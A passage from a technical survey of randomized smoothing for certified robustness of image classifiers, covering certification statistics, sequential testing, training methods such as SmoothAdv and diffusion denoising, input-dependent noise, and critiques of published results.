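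*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) avoids the split by bounding the gap Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) directly. The method uses the two counts together and rules out a gap if every set of vote probabilities with that gap would produce a result as lopsided as the observed one with probability at most α. Liang reports that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 77.4% to 78.0% at radius 0.5, and from 58.2% to 61.4% at radius 2.5.

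At radii from 3.0 to 4.5, the standard method certifies nothing, while the new method's certified accuracy stays at exactly 53.8%. This result is not credible, because the largest radius the standard method can certify is below 3.0, and using the whole of α could raise that limit by only a few per cent. The error probably arises because the calculation replaces Φ⁻¹ with a polynomial, which stays finite where Φ⁻¹ goes to infinity.

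### From one input to a test set

Published results usually give certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the procedure returns the correct label and a radius of at least r. Some of these certificates may be false. With 500 pictures and α = 0.001, the expected number of false ones is at most 0.5. If the noise is independent from picture to picture, the chance of more than four is about one in 6,000. For the ImageNet classifier with 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, subtracting four pictures leaves 48.2%. The same correction covers every radius at once, because the number of pictures whose lower bound on p_A is too high doesn't depend on r.

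Cohen and colleagues derive a general formula. Suppose the procedure certifies a share s of m test pictures at radius r. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy of g on these pictures is at least

(s − α − √(2α(1 − α)ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m))/(1 − α).

The term α is the largest expected share of false certificates, and the next two terms allow for the actual share exceeding this by chance. With ρ = 0.001, the formula lowers 49% on 500 pictures to 48.0%. On the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, the correction is about a quarter of a percentage point. Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected curves for ImageNet, found that the two almost coincide, and reported uncorrected figures.

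A user who needs all the certificates in the set to be right together can divide α by the number of pictures. For 500 pictures, each certificate then has a failure probability of two in a million, which lowers the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

All these statements concern the pictures tested. If a figure of 49% from 500 random pictures is used as an estimate for the full ImageNet test set, its 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, far larger than the error from false certificates.

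Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet pictures because each one took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, or about 15 hours for all 500.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Often the user only wants to know whether the radius reaches a given r, which is the same as whether p_A is above Φ(r/σ). In the running example, a radius of 0.5 requires p_A to be above Φ(1), or 0.841. An ideal sequential test, designed with knowledge of the true value 0.9, would establish this with about 480 votes on average.

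Recalculating the Clopper–Pearson bound after every vote and stopping at the first success can raise the probability of error above α, because each calculation adds another chance of error. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every vote such that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true value. The user can therefore stop at any time and for any reason.

One of Voráček's two ways of constructing confidence sequences recalculates the interval only when the number of votes has doubled, and gives the k-th calculation a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most α however long the sampling continues. The last interval remains valid between calculations, so waiting to recalculate loses little.

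In the other construction, an imaginary gambler for each candidate value p starts with one unit of money and bets on every vote at odds that would be fair if p were the true probability. A unit staked on A pays 1/p if the vote is for A, and a unit staked against A pays 1/(1 − p) if it is not. After H votes for A in t trials, the gambler stakes a fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the current fortune on A and the rest against it. If p is the true value, the bets are fair, and the chance of the fortune ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The user can therefore discard any p whose gambler reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 units at α = 0.001.

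On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček compared both constructions with an earlier scheme by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four fixed sample sizes between 100 and 120,000 and gives each a quarter of α. The average number of votes needed for a decision was:

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed sample sizes | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Confidence sequence, repeated intervals | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
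| Confidence sequence, betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

The reduction in votes depends on how many pictures have a vote close to the threshold. With a retrained network, the betting method needed 2,206 votes at r = 0.5 and the fixed sizes needed 4,150.

These methods keep the full guarantee for each input, but they tell the user only whether the radius reaches r. Estimating p_A accurately still takes many votes. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.01 took nearly 200,000 on average. An input almost exactly at the threshold can also require arbitrarily many votes, so in practice the user has to set a maximum and abstain beyond it.

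Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the saving in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They measured 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image for the betting method and 123.5 for the standard procedure, with practically the same certified accuracy. But methods that stop early still have to run the base classifier on noisy copies of every new input (*RRISE*, 2026).

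### Replacing the votes with an approximation

Lin and colleagues avoid those runs with a method they call Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. It runs the network once on the clean picture and calculates how its internal features would respond to small changes in the pixels. Treating this response as linear, the method predicts that under noise the network's raw class scores follow a Gaussian distribution. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of numbers that sum to 1. The method draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, which takes little compute, and counts how often A has the highest probability. It calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count and applies σΦ⁻¹ to the bound.

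On CIFAR-10, this reduced the time per image from 9.8 seconds to 0.7. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, it reduced the time for a different network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

The Clopper–Pearson bound here covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, and nothing bounds the difference between that distribution and the real votes of f. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one implied by their Gaussian scores, provided the scores vary little under noise. They do not bound the error of the linear approximation, which they justify only for small noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, and there is no reason to expect a network to be linear over that distance. The guarantee for each input therefore depends on an unverified assumption.

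The results in Laplace-Bridged Smoothing suggest that the assumption fails badly. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, the standard procedure found a provable majority for the correct label on only 8.4% of the pictures. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certified 85.4% of them, and 75.2% at a radius of 1.0, which requires the correct label to receive at least 97.7% of the votes. So for about two thirds of the pictures, the approximation puts the correct label's share at 97.7% or more, but 100,000 real votes give no clear majority for it. The votes define the smoothed classifier, so these radii are not certificates for it.

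### Guarantees that hold on average

The quick check from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, described earlier, approves a picture if f's confidence on one noisy copy is above a threshold. Tuning that threshold still requires the full certification. The user collects a few hundred unlabelled pictures from the same source as the future inputs and runs the full certification on each. Every picture that passes the check but fails the full certification counts as a possible false approval, and the user picks the lowest threshold that keeps these rare enough.

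As calculated earlier, at radius 0.14 and σ = 0.5, a permitted false-approval rate of 5% means a limit of 2.7% on the tuning pictures. The tuning rule adds one imaginary failure to allow for the next, unseen picture, so with 500 tuning pictures the check may approve at most 12 that lack a certificate.

On ImageNet, the full procedure certified 70% of the pictures, using 2,000 runs of the network per picture. With 51 runs, 50 of them to determine the label, 56% passed the check. Running the full certification whenever a picture failed the check raised the share to 72%, but took 829 runs on average.

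The savings come with a weaker guarantee. Ordinary certification limits the failure probability for each input separately. Here the 5% limit applies to an average over future inputs, the choice of tuning pictures and the noise, so the check may fail much more often on a rare class or an unusual kind of picture if it fails less often elsewhere. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so if the check approves 56% of them, up to 9% of the approved ones could have a changed label. The guarantee no longer holds if the clean inputs start to come from a different source, but the user can then retune the threshold on recent pictures.

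The check also becomes less useful at larger radii. At radius 0.5, it approved 29% of the pictures, while the full procedure certified 55%. At radius 0.75, the limit on the failure rate among the tuning pictures falls to 0.08%. With 500 tuning pictures, the one imaginary failure alone makes the rate 0.2%, so no threshold meets the limit and the check cannot approve any pictures.

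## Choosing the noise level and training the base classifier

Randomised smoothing requires choosing the noise level σ and the base classifier f before counting any votes. The certificate is valid for any choice, but a poor one results in few certified inputs or small certified radii.

### What more noise gains and loses

A larger noise level σ directly increases the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), but it also lowers p_A because f makes more mistakes on noisier images. In the running example, a 90% vote at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. Doubling σ to 1.0 increases the radius only if A still gets more than 74% of the votes, and halving it to 0.25 does so only if A gets more than 99.5%.

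In 2019, Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off by training a separate 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for each noise level. The table below gives their certified accuracies in per cent. The column for radius 0 shows the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean test images.

| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
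| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ. On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network, the pattern was the same:

| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

Suppose a user needs a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The ceiling rules out any σ below 0.5/3.81, or 0.13. Above that, a picture needs a vote of at least Φ(0.5/σ), which is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1.0. In the table, 42%, 43% and 34% of pictures reach these votes with the correct label. The share is one point higher at σ = 0.5 than at σ = 0.25, but ordinary accuracy is 11 points lower, so most users would do better with 0.25. For a radius of 1.0, σ = 0.25 is slightly too small, and the other two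 values tie at 22%. Here 0.5 is the better choice because its ordinary accuracy is 19 points higher. In both cases the better σ is half the required radius, and the same ratio gives the best ImageNet results at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0.

The user has to fix σ in advance because it is part of the definition of g. Certifying a picture at three noise levels and keeping the largest radius would mix the certificates of three different classifiers. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the σ with the largest certified radius varies a great deal from one CIFAR-10 picture to the next, so any fixed value is a compromise. Letting σ depend on the input requires an additional proof. Published comparisons usually report the best of three noise levels at each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a row.

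### Why larger pictures tolerate more noise

The formula for the radius doesn't include the number of pixels, and a radius of 0.5 might seem less impressive for a large photograph than for a small one. Cohen and colleagues argue that large images remain recognisable under stronger noise. In their example with σ = 0.5, a hummingbird is easy to make out at 224 × 224 pixels but not at 56 × 56.

They prove a version of this by averaging. Adding noise of level 2σ to a picture of 2k × 2k pixels and then averaging each 2 × 2 block gives a k × k picture with noise of level σ, because the average of four independent noise values has half their standard deviation. Any smoothed classifier for the small picture therefore gives one for the large picture, with the same votes, twice the noise level and twice the certified radius.

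The longer radius gives the same guarantee per pixel. The large picture has four times as many pixels, so changing every pixel by the same amount produces a perturbation twice as long. The adversary therefore does not need to make a more visible change. Large pictures do better only to the extent that a classifier can use the detail that averaging removes.

### Training on noisy copies

The votes come from noisy copies of the input, which ordinary training doesn't include. At σ = 0.5, the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture are far from anything in the training data. Lin and colleagues list results for Laplace and uniform noise instead of Gaussian, with certificates that measure a perturbation by the sum of its absolute pixel changes. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, networks with ordinary training had certified accuracies between 10% and 13%, where giving every picture the same label would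 get 10%. Networks trained on noisy copies had certified accuracies between 56% and 70%.

Lecuyer and colleagues, and then Cohen and colleagues, solved this by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every picture during training. To see why this raises the vote, let F(z) be the confidence that the network gives to the correct label at the point z. Training needs a gradient, which a count of votes does not provide, so we replace the vote probability by the average confidence E[F(x + ε)]. We would like to make its logarithm as large as possible. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

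log E[F(x + ε)] ≥ E[log F(x + ε)].

The right-hand side is the negative of the standard cross-entropy training loss, averaged over noisy copies. Reducing this loss therefore raises a lower bound on the quantity we want.

Cohen and colleagues trained networks at one noise level and certified them at another. When they certified at σ = 0.5, every mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and training with too little noise lowered it more than training with too much.

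### Training against attacks on the vote

Noise training improves the vote at x but does nothing about the directions in which the vote falls fastest. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training aimed at the smoothed classifier, a method they call SmoothAdv. For each training picture, they look for the perturbation δ, up to a chosen length, that maximises

−log E[F(x + δ + ε)].

In practice, the attack draws between one and eight noise vectors, averages the network's confidences on the resulting noisy copies, and moves the perturbation δ a few steps along the gradient. The network is then trained on noisy copies of the attacked picture, made with the same noise vectors. The attack uses confidences because votes have no useful gradient, but the certificate still depends on vote counts.

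Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack with the logarithm inside the average, maximising E[−log F(x + δ + ε)], and found it ineffective. With two noisy copies of an input, for example, one perturbation might leave confidences of 0.9 and 0.0001 in the correct label, and another 0.3 and 0.3. The second does more damage because it lowers the average confidence to 0.3, compared with 0.45 for the first. But with the logarithm inside, the first scores 4.7 and the second only 1.2, because a single copy with almost no confidence dominates the average. The attack therefore favours lowering the confidence on copies that are already misclassified, which doesn't change the smoothed classifier's majority vote. With the logarithm outside, the scores are 0.8 and 1.2, so the attack picks the second perturbation.

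Noise training can keep the logarithm inside the expectation over the noise, but the attack cannot. By Jensen's inequality, the loss with the logarithm inside is an upper bound on the true loss, which has the logarithm outside. Training minimises this upper bound, which also limits the true loss. An attack needs to maximise the true loss, and a large upper bound doesn't show that the true loss is large.

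On ImageNet, with the same 50-layer network, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks f instead of the vote, produced noticeably smaller certified radii. SmoothAdv is a heuristic and guarantees nothing by itself, but the certificate is still valid because the user computes it from fresh votes after training ends.

### Rewarding agreement between noisy copies

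The certified radius depends on how many noisy copies get the same label, not on the network's confidence in that label. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore add a penalty for disagreement between copies to the noise-training loss, weighted by λ. For each training picture, they run the network on two noisy copies, average the two sets of class confidences, and penalise the cross-entropy between each set and the average.

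The penalty has two parts. The first measures how far the individual outputs are from their average, and the second, the entropy of the average, measures how undecided that average is. The entropy term matters because a network can make its outputs agree perfectly by giving every class the same confidence on every copy. When Jeong and Shin tried penalties without this term, strong settings often pushed the network towards this useless solution.

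They compared the methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set with one architecture, the 110-layer network, and 100,000 votes per picture. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy in per cent was:

| Training method | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies only | 76.6 | 61.2 | 42.2 | 25.1 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 |
| Consistency | 75.9 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 46.9 |
| SmoothAdv and consistency | 73.3 | 66.3 | 57.7 | 49.3 |

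Consistency training nearly doubles certified accuracy at radius 0.75 and lowers ordinary accuracy by less than a percentage point. At σ = 0.5, it took 8.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 4.6 for noise training alone and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. The SmoothAdv results also benefited from a search over hundreds of trained models, while consistency training has one important setting, λ.

Raising λ lengthens the radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. At σ = 0.5, raising λ from 10 to 20 lowered ordinary accuracy from 64.8% to 59.0% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 16.1% to 21.0%. With a large enough λ, the network often gives every input the longest possible radius and is no more accurate than chance.

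A classifier that always returns the same label is robust at every radius, so its certified accuracy never falls as the radius grows. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) warns about this extreme case and recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 such a classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius, more than the 8% that the 2019 network with σ = 0.5 got at radius 1.5.

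### Removing the noise before classifying

Because the certificate allows any base classifier, f can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. Researchers introduced this idea, denoised smoothing, in 2020, but their denoisers were weak, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 33%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised it to 71% by using a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser, without further training.

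A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. Its training inputs have the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where the noise has standard deviation 1 and a ranges from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). Randomised smoothing produces x + ε, with no scaling. Multiplying x + ε by √a gives an input of the same form as the training inputs if σ² = (1 − a)/a. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances, so σ = 0.5 on the usual 0 to 1 scale becomes 1.0. The matching value of a is then 0.5, so the user multiplies the noisy picture by √0.5 ≈ 0.71, runs the denoiser once and passes the result to the classifier.

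To generate a picture, a diffusion model normally takes many small steps and adds a little fresh noise after each one. Carlini and colleagues found that this works worse than a single step for denoising a classifier's input. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the many-step process adds sharp details that were not in the original and may lead the classifier to recognise a different object. A many-step method without fresh noise avoids this problem. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised copies from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy instead of one.

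Training a diffusion model on a wide range of noise levels also helps. Carlini and colleagues trained one model only at noise level 0.5 and another on the full range, then tested both at 0.5. A standard classifier correctly labelled 60% of the images denoised by the first model and 72% of those denoised by the second.

Their ImageNet classifier was a 305-million-parameter transformer, much larger than the networks of 2019. At σ = 0.25, it had 82.8% ordinary accuracy and 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. At σ = 0.5, it had 77.1% ordinary accuracy and 54.3% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. In their comparison, an earlier method is slightly ahead at radii 1.5 and 2.0 and well ahead at 3.0 (23.4% to 13.1%), although they state that they beat all earlier methods up to radius 2. They suspect that the denoiser invents content when the noise is very strong.

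The number of votes is probably part of the reason too. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 votes per ImageNet picture, while Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. Certifying a radius of 3σ allows at most 3 wrong votes in 10,000 but about 100 in 100,000, roughly three times the share. The results at 1.5 (with σ = 0.5) and 3.0 (with σ = 1.0) are both at exactly 3σ. With more votes, the method would probably have led at 1.5, though not at 3.0.

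Extra data accounts for little of the gain on CIFAR-10. The classifier had first learned from a much larger collection of pictures, so Carlini and colleagues also tested one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. After further training on denoised pictures, it reached 63.8% at radius 0.5, against 65.5% for the larger classifier with the same further training.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, use the diffusion model itself instead of a separate classifier. They add more noise to a noisy copy of the picture, have the model reconstruct the picture once for each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest reconstruction error. The errors approximate how probable the picture is under each label, and Bayes' theorem turns these probabilities into a classification. They first tried to certify such a classifier without votes, by bounding how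 fast its output can change. That method can never certify a radius above 0.39, and the average radius was 0.16. They then adapted the classifier to noisy inputs and used it as the base classifier for ordinary smoothing.

With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and no extra data, the method certified 82.2% of pictures at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. These figures come from 512 test pictures, so the 70.7% has a margin of error of about 4 points. The method is extremely slow because each picture takes 100 million runs of the diffusion model (10,000 noisy copies × 1,000 reconstructions per copy × 10 labels). The paper gives the total as a billion.

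### Adapting a large classifier with few new parameters

Retraining a large classifier on noisy pictures takes a lot of computation, and a diffusion model adds computation to every vote. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, instead freeze the classifier and train a small number of additional parameters on noisy copies. One of their methods, LoRA, leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank-2 correction, LoRA trains 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824. In a classifier with 86.6 million parameters, it trained 81,000. Another method inserts trainable vectors alongside the pieces of the picture at every layer, and a third adds small trainable layers.

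Fu and Wang report certified accuracy of over 98% on CIFAR-10, 20 points above the best denoising result. The comparison is not valid because their table lists their own results by noise level and the competing results by radius, so their 98.2% at σ = 0.25 is compared with other methods' accuracy at radius 0.25. The figures also contradict each other. A picture counts as certified only if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly, yet LoRA's certified accuracy of 98.2% is higher than its ordinary accuracy of 97.0%, and one ImageNet entry lists 61% certified accuracy and 3.9% ordinary accuracy. In the paper's own ImageNet results, diffusion denoising is about 10 points ahead of LoRA. The idea of adapting a large classifier with little compute is sound, but these numbers don't show how well it works.

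### The best results and where they come from

The figures below are the highest certified accuracies among these methods and the baselines they were compared with. They exclude the results of Fu and Wang and those of Lin and colleagues, which are not certificates for the voted classifier. DRT is a 2021 method that trains several networks as an ensemble.

| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Method |
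|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 82.2% | 91.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 70.7% | 91.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 54.5% | 91.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40% | 62% | Salman and colleagues, extra data |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 71.1% | 82.8% | Carlini and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 54.3% | 77.1% | Carlini and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 39.8% | 49.8% | DRT |
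| ImageNet | 2.0 | 30.4% | 49.8% | DRT |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 23.4% | 49.8% | DRT |

Progress has been much greater at small radii than at large ones. The CIFAR-10 figure at radius 1.0 dates from 2019, and Chen and colleagues came close with 38.2% but did not pass it. In December 2025, Sun and colleagues still described diffusion denoising as the state of the art at small radii and used it as their baseline.

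Differences of a few points in certified accuracy between papers mean little. When Sun and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 method of Carlini and colleagues at σ = 0.25, they got 57.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0% in the original paper. They used 10,000 votes instead of 100,000, but that should lower accuracy by only about one point at this radius.

Since 2019, all of these training methods have used the same certificate formula, that of Cohen and colleagues, and Salman and colleagues state that their gains come only from better base classifiers. At σ = 0.25, the vote was strong enough to certify a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet images in 2019 and 71% in 2022. The earlier rise to 49%, from the 16% that Lecuyer and colleagues reached at this radius, was partly due to the better formula.

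### What smoothing costs in ordinary accuracy

The same comparison shows how much accuracy smoothing loses on clean pictures. An ordinary 50-layer network gets about 76% of ImageNet right, and the 2019 smoothed version got 67% at σ = 0.25, a loss of 9 points. The transformer that Carlini and colleagues used gets 88.6% by itself and 82.8% after denoising and voting, a loss of 6 points. On CIFAR-10, the loss at this noise level fell from about 16 points to 7, with some further training on denoised pictures.

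At σ = 1.0, the loss in clean accuracy has hardly changed. On ImageNet, it was about 32 points in 2019 and 29 in 2022. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier got 47% of clean pictures right in 2019. The diffusion denoiser with an unmodified classifier got 49.5%, although that classifier gets 97.9% right without noise. Noise this strong may hide what a 32 × 32-pixel picture shows, in which case a better network could recover only part of the loss.

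## Changing the noise or the kind of perturbation

The certificate so far assumes that the Gaussian noise has the same level for every pixel and every picture, and that the adversary's change is measured by its Euclidean length. If any of these assumptions changes, the formula for the radius may fail, but the likelihood-ratio argument behind it still works.

### Different noise levels for different pixels

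Suppose pixel value i gets independent Gaussian noise of its own level σᵢ. Dividing every coordinate by its noise level turns this back into the standard case with σ = 1, and the perturbation then has length √((δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + …). If the noise in different pixels is also correlated, with covariance matrix Σ, this length becomes √(δ·Σ⁻¹δ). It replaces ‖δ‖/σ in the shift bound, so the vote for A stays above one half as long as

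√(δ·Σ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The perturbations that satisfy this form an ellipsoid instead of a ball. With two pixel values, noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0, and a 90% vote, it is an ellipse that extends 0.32 from its center in the first direction and 1.28 in the second. The perturbation (0.3, 0.3), which has a Euclidean length of 0.42, lies inside the ellipse, and A keeps at least 52% of the vote. The worst region is still a half-space, but its boundary is now perpendicular to Σ⁻¹δ, which is (4.8, 0.3) in this example. This vector points almost entirely along the axis of the first pixel, where there is less noise and a shift is easier to detect.

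In the usual ℓ2 sense, the certified radius is only the shortest half-axis, 0.32. Unequal noise helps if the classifier tolerates much more noise in some directions than in others. *ANCER* (2021) searches for the noise levels that give the largest-volume ellipsoid that still contains the best ball equal noise can certify. It maximises the d-th root of the volume, which is sensible because making every half-axis of a CIFAR-10 ellipsoid just 1% longer multiplies the volume itself by about 19 trillion.

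*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reduces the image to a small number of directions and adds the noise there. Changes in the discarded directions cannot affect the classification, so the certified region extends without limit along them.

### A noise level that depends on the picture

The formula assumes that x and x + δ get the same noise. Unequal noise alone does not violate this assumption, but choosing noise levels separately for each picture, as ANCER does, can. The noise level is then a function σ(x), so the attacked picture may get a different level from the original.

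Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out what happens then. Let σ₀ be the noise level at x and σ₁ the level at x + δ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

d·ln(σ₀/σ₁) + ‖z − x‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x − δ‖²/(2σ₁²).

If the noise has standard deviation σ₀ at x and a different value σ₁ at x + δ, the squared terms in z no longer cancel in the likelihood ratio, so the boundary curves. When σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the ratio of the density at x + δ to the density at x is highest inside a ball, so the worst-case classifier returns another class inside the ball and A outside it. When σ₁ is larger, the two regions swap. The ball's centre lies on the line through x and x + δ, usually far from both points. For example, when σ₁ is 1% below σ₀, the centre is about 50 times as far from x as x + δ is. The probability of a ball under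 Gaussian noise has no simple formula, but software can compute it from the non-central chi-squared distribution.

When the input has many dimensions, the votes counted at one noise level can guarantee practically nothing about the votes at a slightly different level. Suppose σ₀ is 0.5, σ₁ is 0.475 and δ is zero, so that only the noise level changes. With a single pixel value, the worst-case classifier's vote for A falls only from 90% to 89.5%, because one draw gives almost no evidence of a 5% difference in spread. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has a typical length of 27.7 at σ₀ and 26.3 at σ₁, and the length varies by only about 0.35 at either level. A classifier that returns A whenever the noise is longer than 27.26 therefore gives A 90% of the vote at σ₀ and 0.3% at σ₁, since a single noisy copy is enough to identify the noise level almost with certainty.

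The gap between the typical lengths grows as √d while the variation stays the same, so the tolerable relative difference between σ₀ and σ₁ shrinks as 1/√d. Súkeník and colleagues calculated ratios σ₁/σ₀ below which no certificate is possible at any distance:

| Dataset | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
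| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

The last column is about the most that 100,000 unanimous votes can establish. The real limits are stricter. For CIFAR-10 at a 90% vote, calculating directly from the lengths, as above, gives 0.984 instead of 0.973. Certifying a positive distance requires the two levels to be even closer.

A valid certificate is possible if σ(x) varies slowly enough. Súkeník and colleagues require that ln σ(x) change by at most r per unit of distance, so within a distance R, σ stays between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). They prove that only these two extremes need checking. The certified radius is the largest R at which A keeps its majority in both cases. In their main design, σ rises with the average distance to the 20 nearest training pictures. They set r to 0.01 or 0.02, so σ can change by only 1% or 2% per unit of distance.

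Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved slightly at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because it no longer dropped so abruptly at the sampling ceiling, but was generally worse at 0.5. Accuracy on clean images did not change significantly. The computation was too numerically unstable for ImageNet.

Súkeník and colleagues also reject the results of several earlier methods, including ANCER, which optimise the noise for each test image and then apply the ordinary formula. An attacked image would get its own optimised noise, and these methods don't limit how much that noise can differ from the noise used for the original image.

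### Keeping the noise level constant nearby

The limit applies when the noise level varies within the certified distance of x, so a function σ(x) that is constant within that distance and jumps further away avoids it. Some earlier methods did this by storing a ball around each test image and reusing its noise level inside the ball, but their answers then depended on the order the images arrived in.

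In Dual Randomized Smoothing, Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level. Certification has three steps:

1. A selection network votes on noisy copies of the picture, with fixed noise, for one of a few levels such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The usual formula gives a radius R_σ within which the selected level cannot change.
2. The label classifier votes on fresh noisy copies at the selected level, which gives a radius R_c for the label.
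3. The certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

For any perturbation shorter than both R_σ and R_c, the attacked picture gets the same noise level as x and therefore the same label. Suppose the selection noise is 1.0 and 95% of the votes select level 0.5, which gives R_σ = 1.64. If A then gets 90% of the label votes, R_c is 0.64, which is also the final radius because it is the smaller of the two. If only 60% of the votes had selected 0.5, R_σ and the final radius would both be 0.25. The failure probability α is split equally between the two votes.

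The extra freedom comes from σ being locally constant. All pictures within the final radius share one noise level, so the proof could use either the Lipschitz property of the vote or the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Sun and colleagues instead credit the freedom to their choice of the Lipschitz property over the lemma.

They compared the method with Multiscale, a 2024 method that always uses the highest noise level at which it can certify the picture, and with the fixed-noise diffusion denoising of Carlini and colleagues. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 votes, in per cent, was:

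| Method | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

The dual method's published gains of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75 are relative to Multiscale. Fixed noise at σ = 0.5 does better than the dual method at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even though only the dual method's classifier had further training. The dual method is ahead only at radii that σ = 0.5 cannot certify.

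On ImageNet, the method has 60.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, compared with 64.4% and 52.4% for fixed noise of 0.5. At radius 2.0 it has 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for fixed noise of 1.0. The method therefore gives one classifier that works at both small and large radii, but it is a few points less accurate at most individual radii and takes about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing.

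### Other ways of measuring the perturbation

Euclidean length is one of several measures used to limit an adversary's perturbation δ. The ℓ1 length ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and the ℓ∞ length ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any one value. A limit of 8/255 in ℓ∞, a common test for image classifiers, lets the adversary change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

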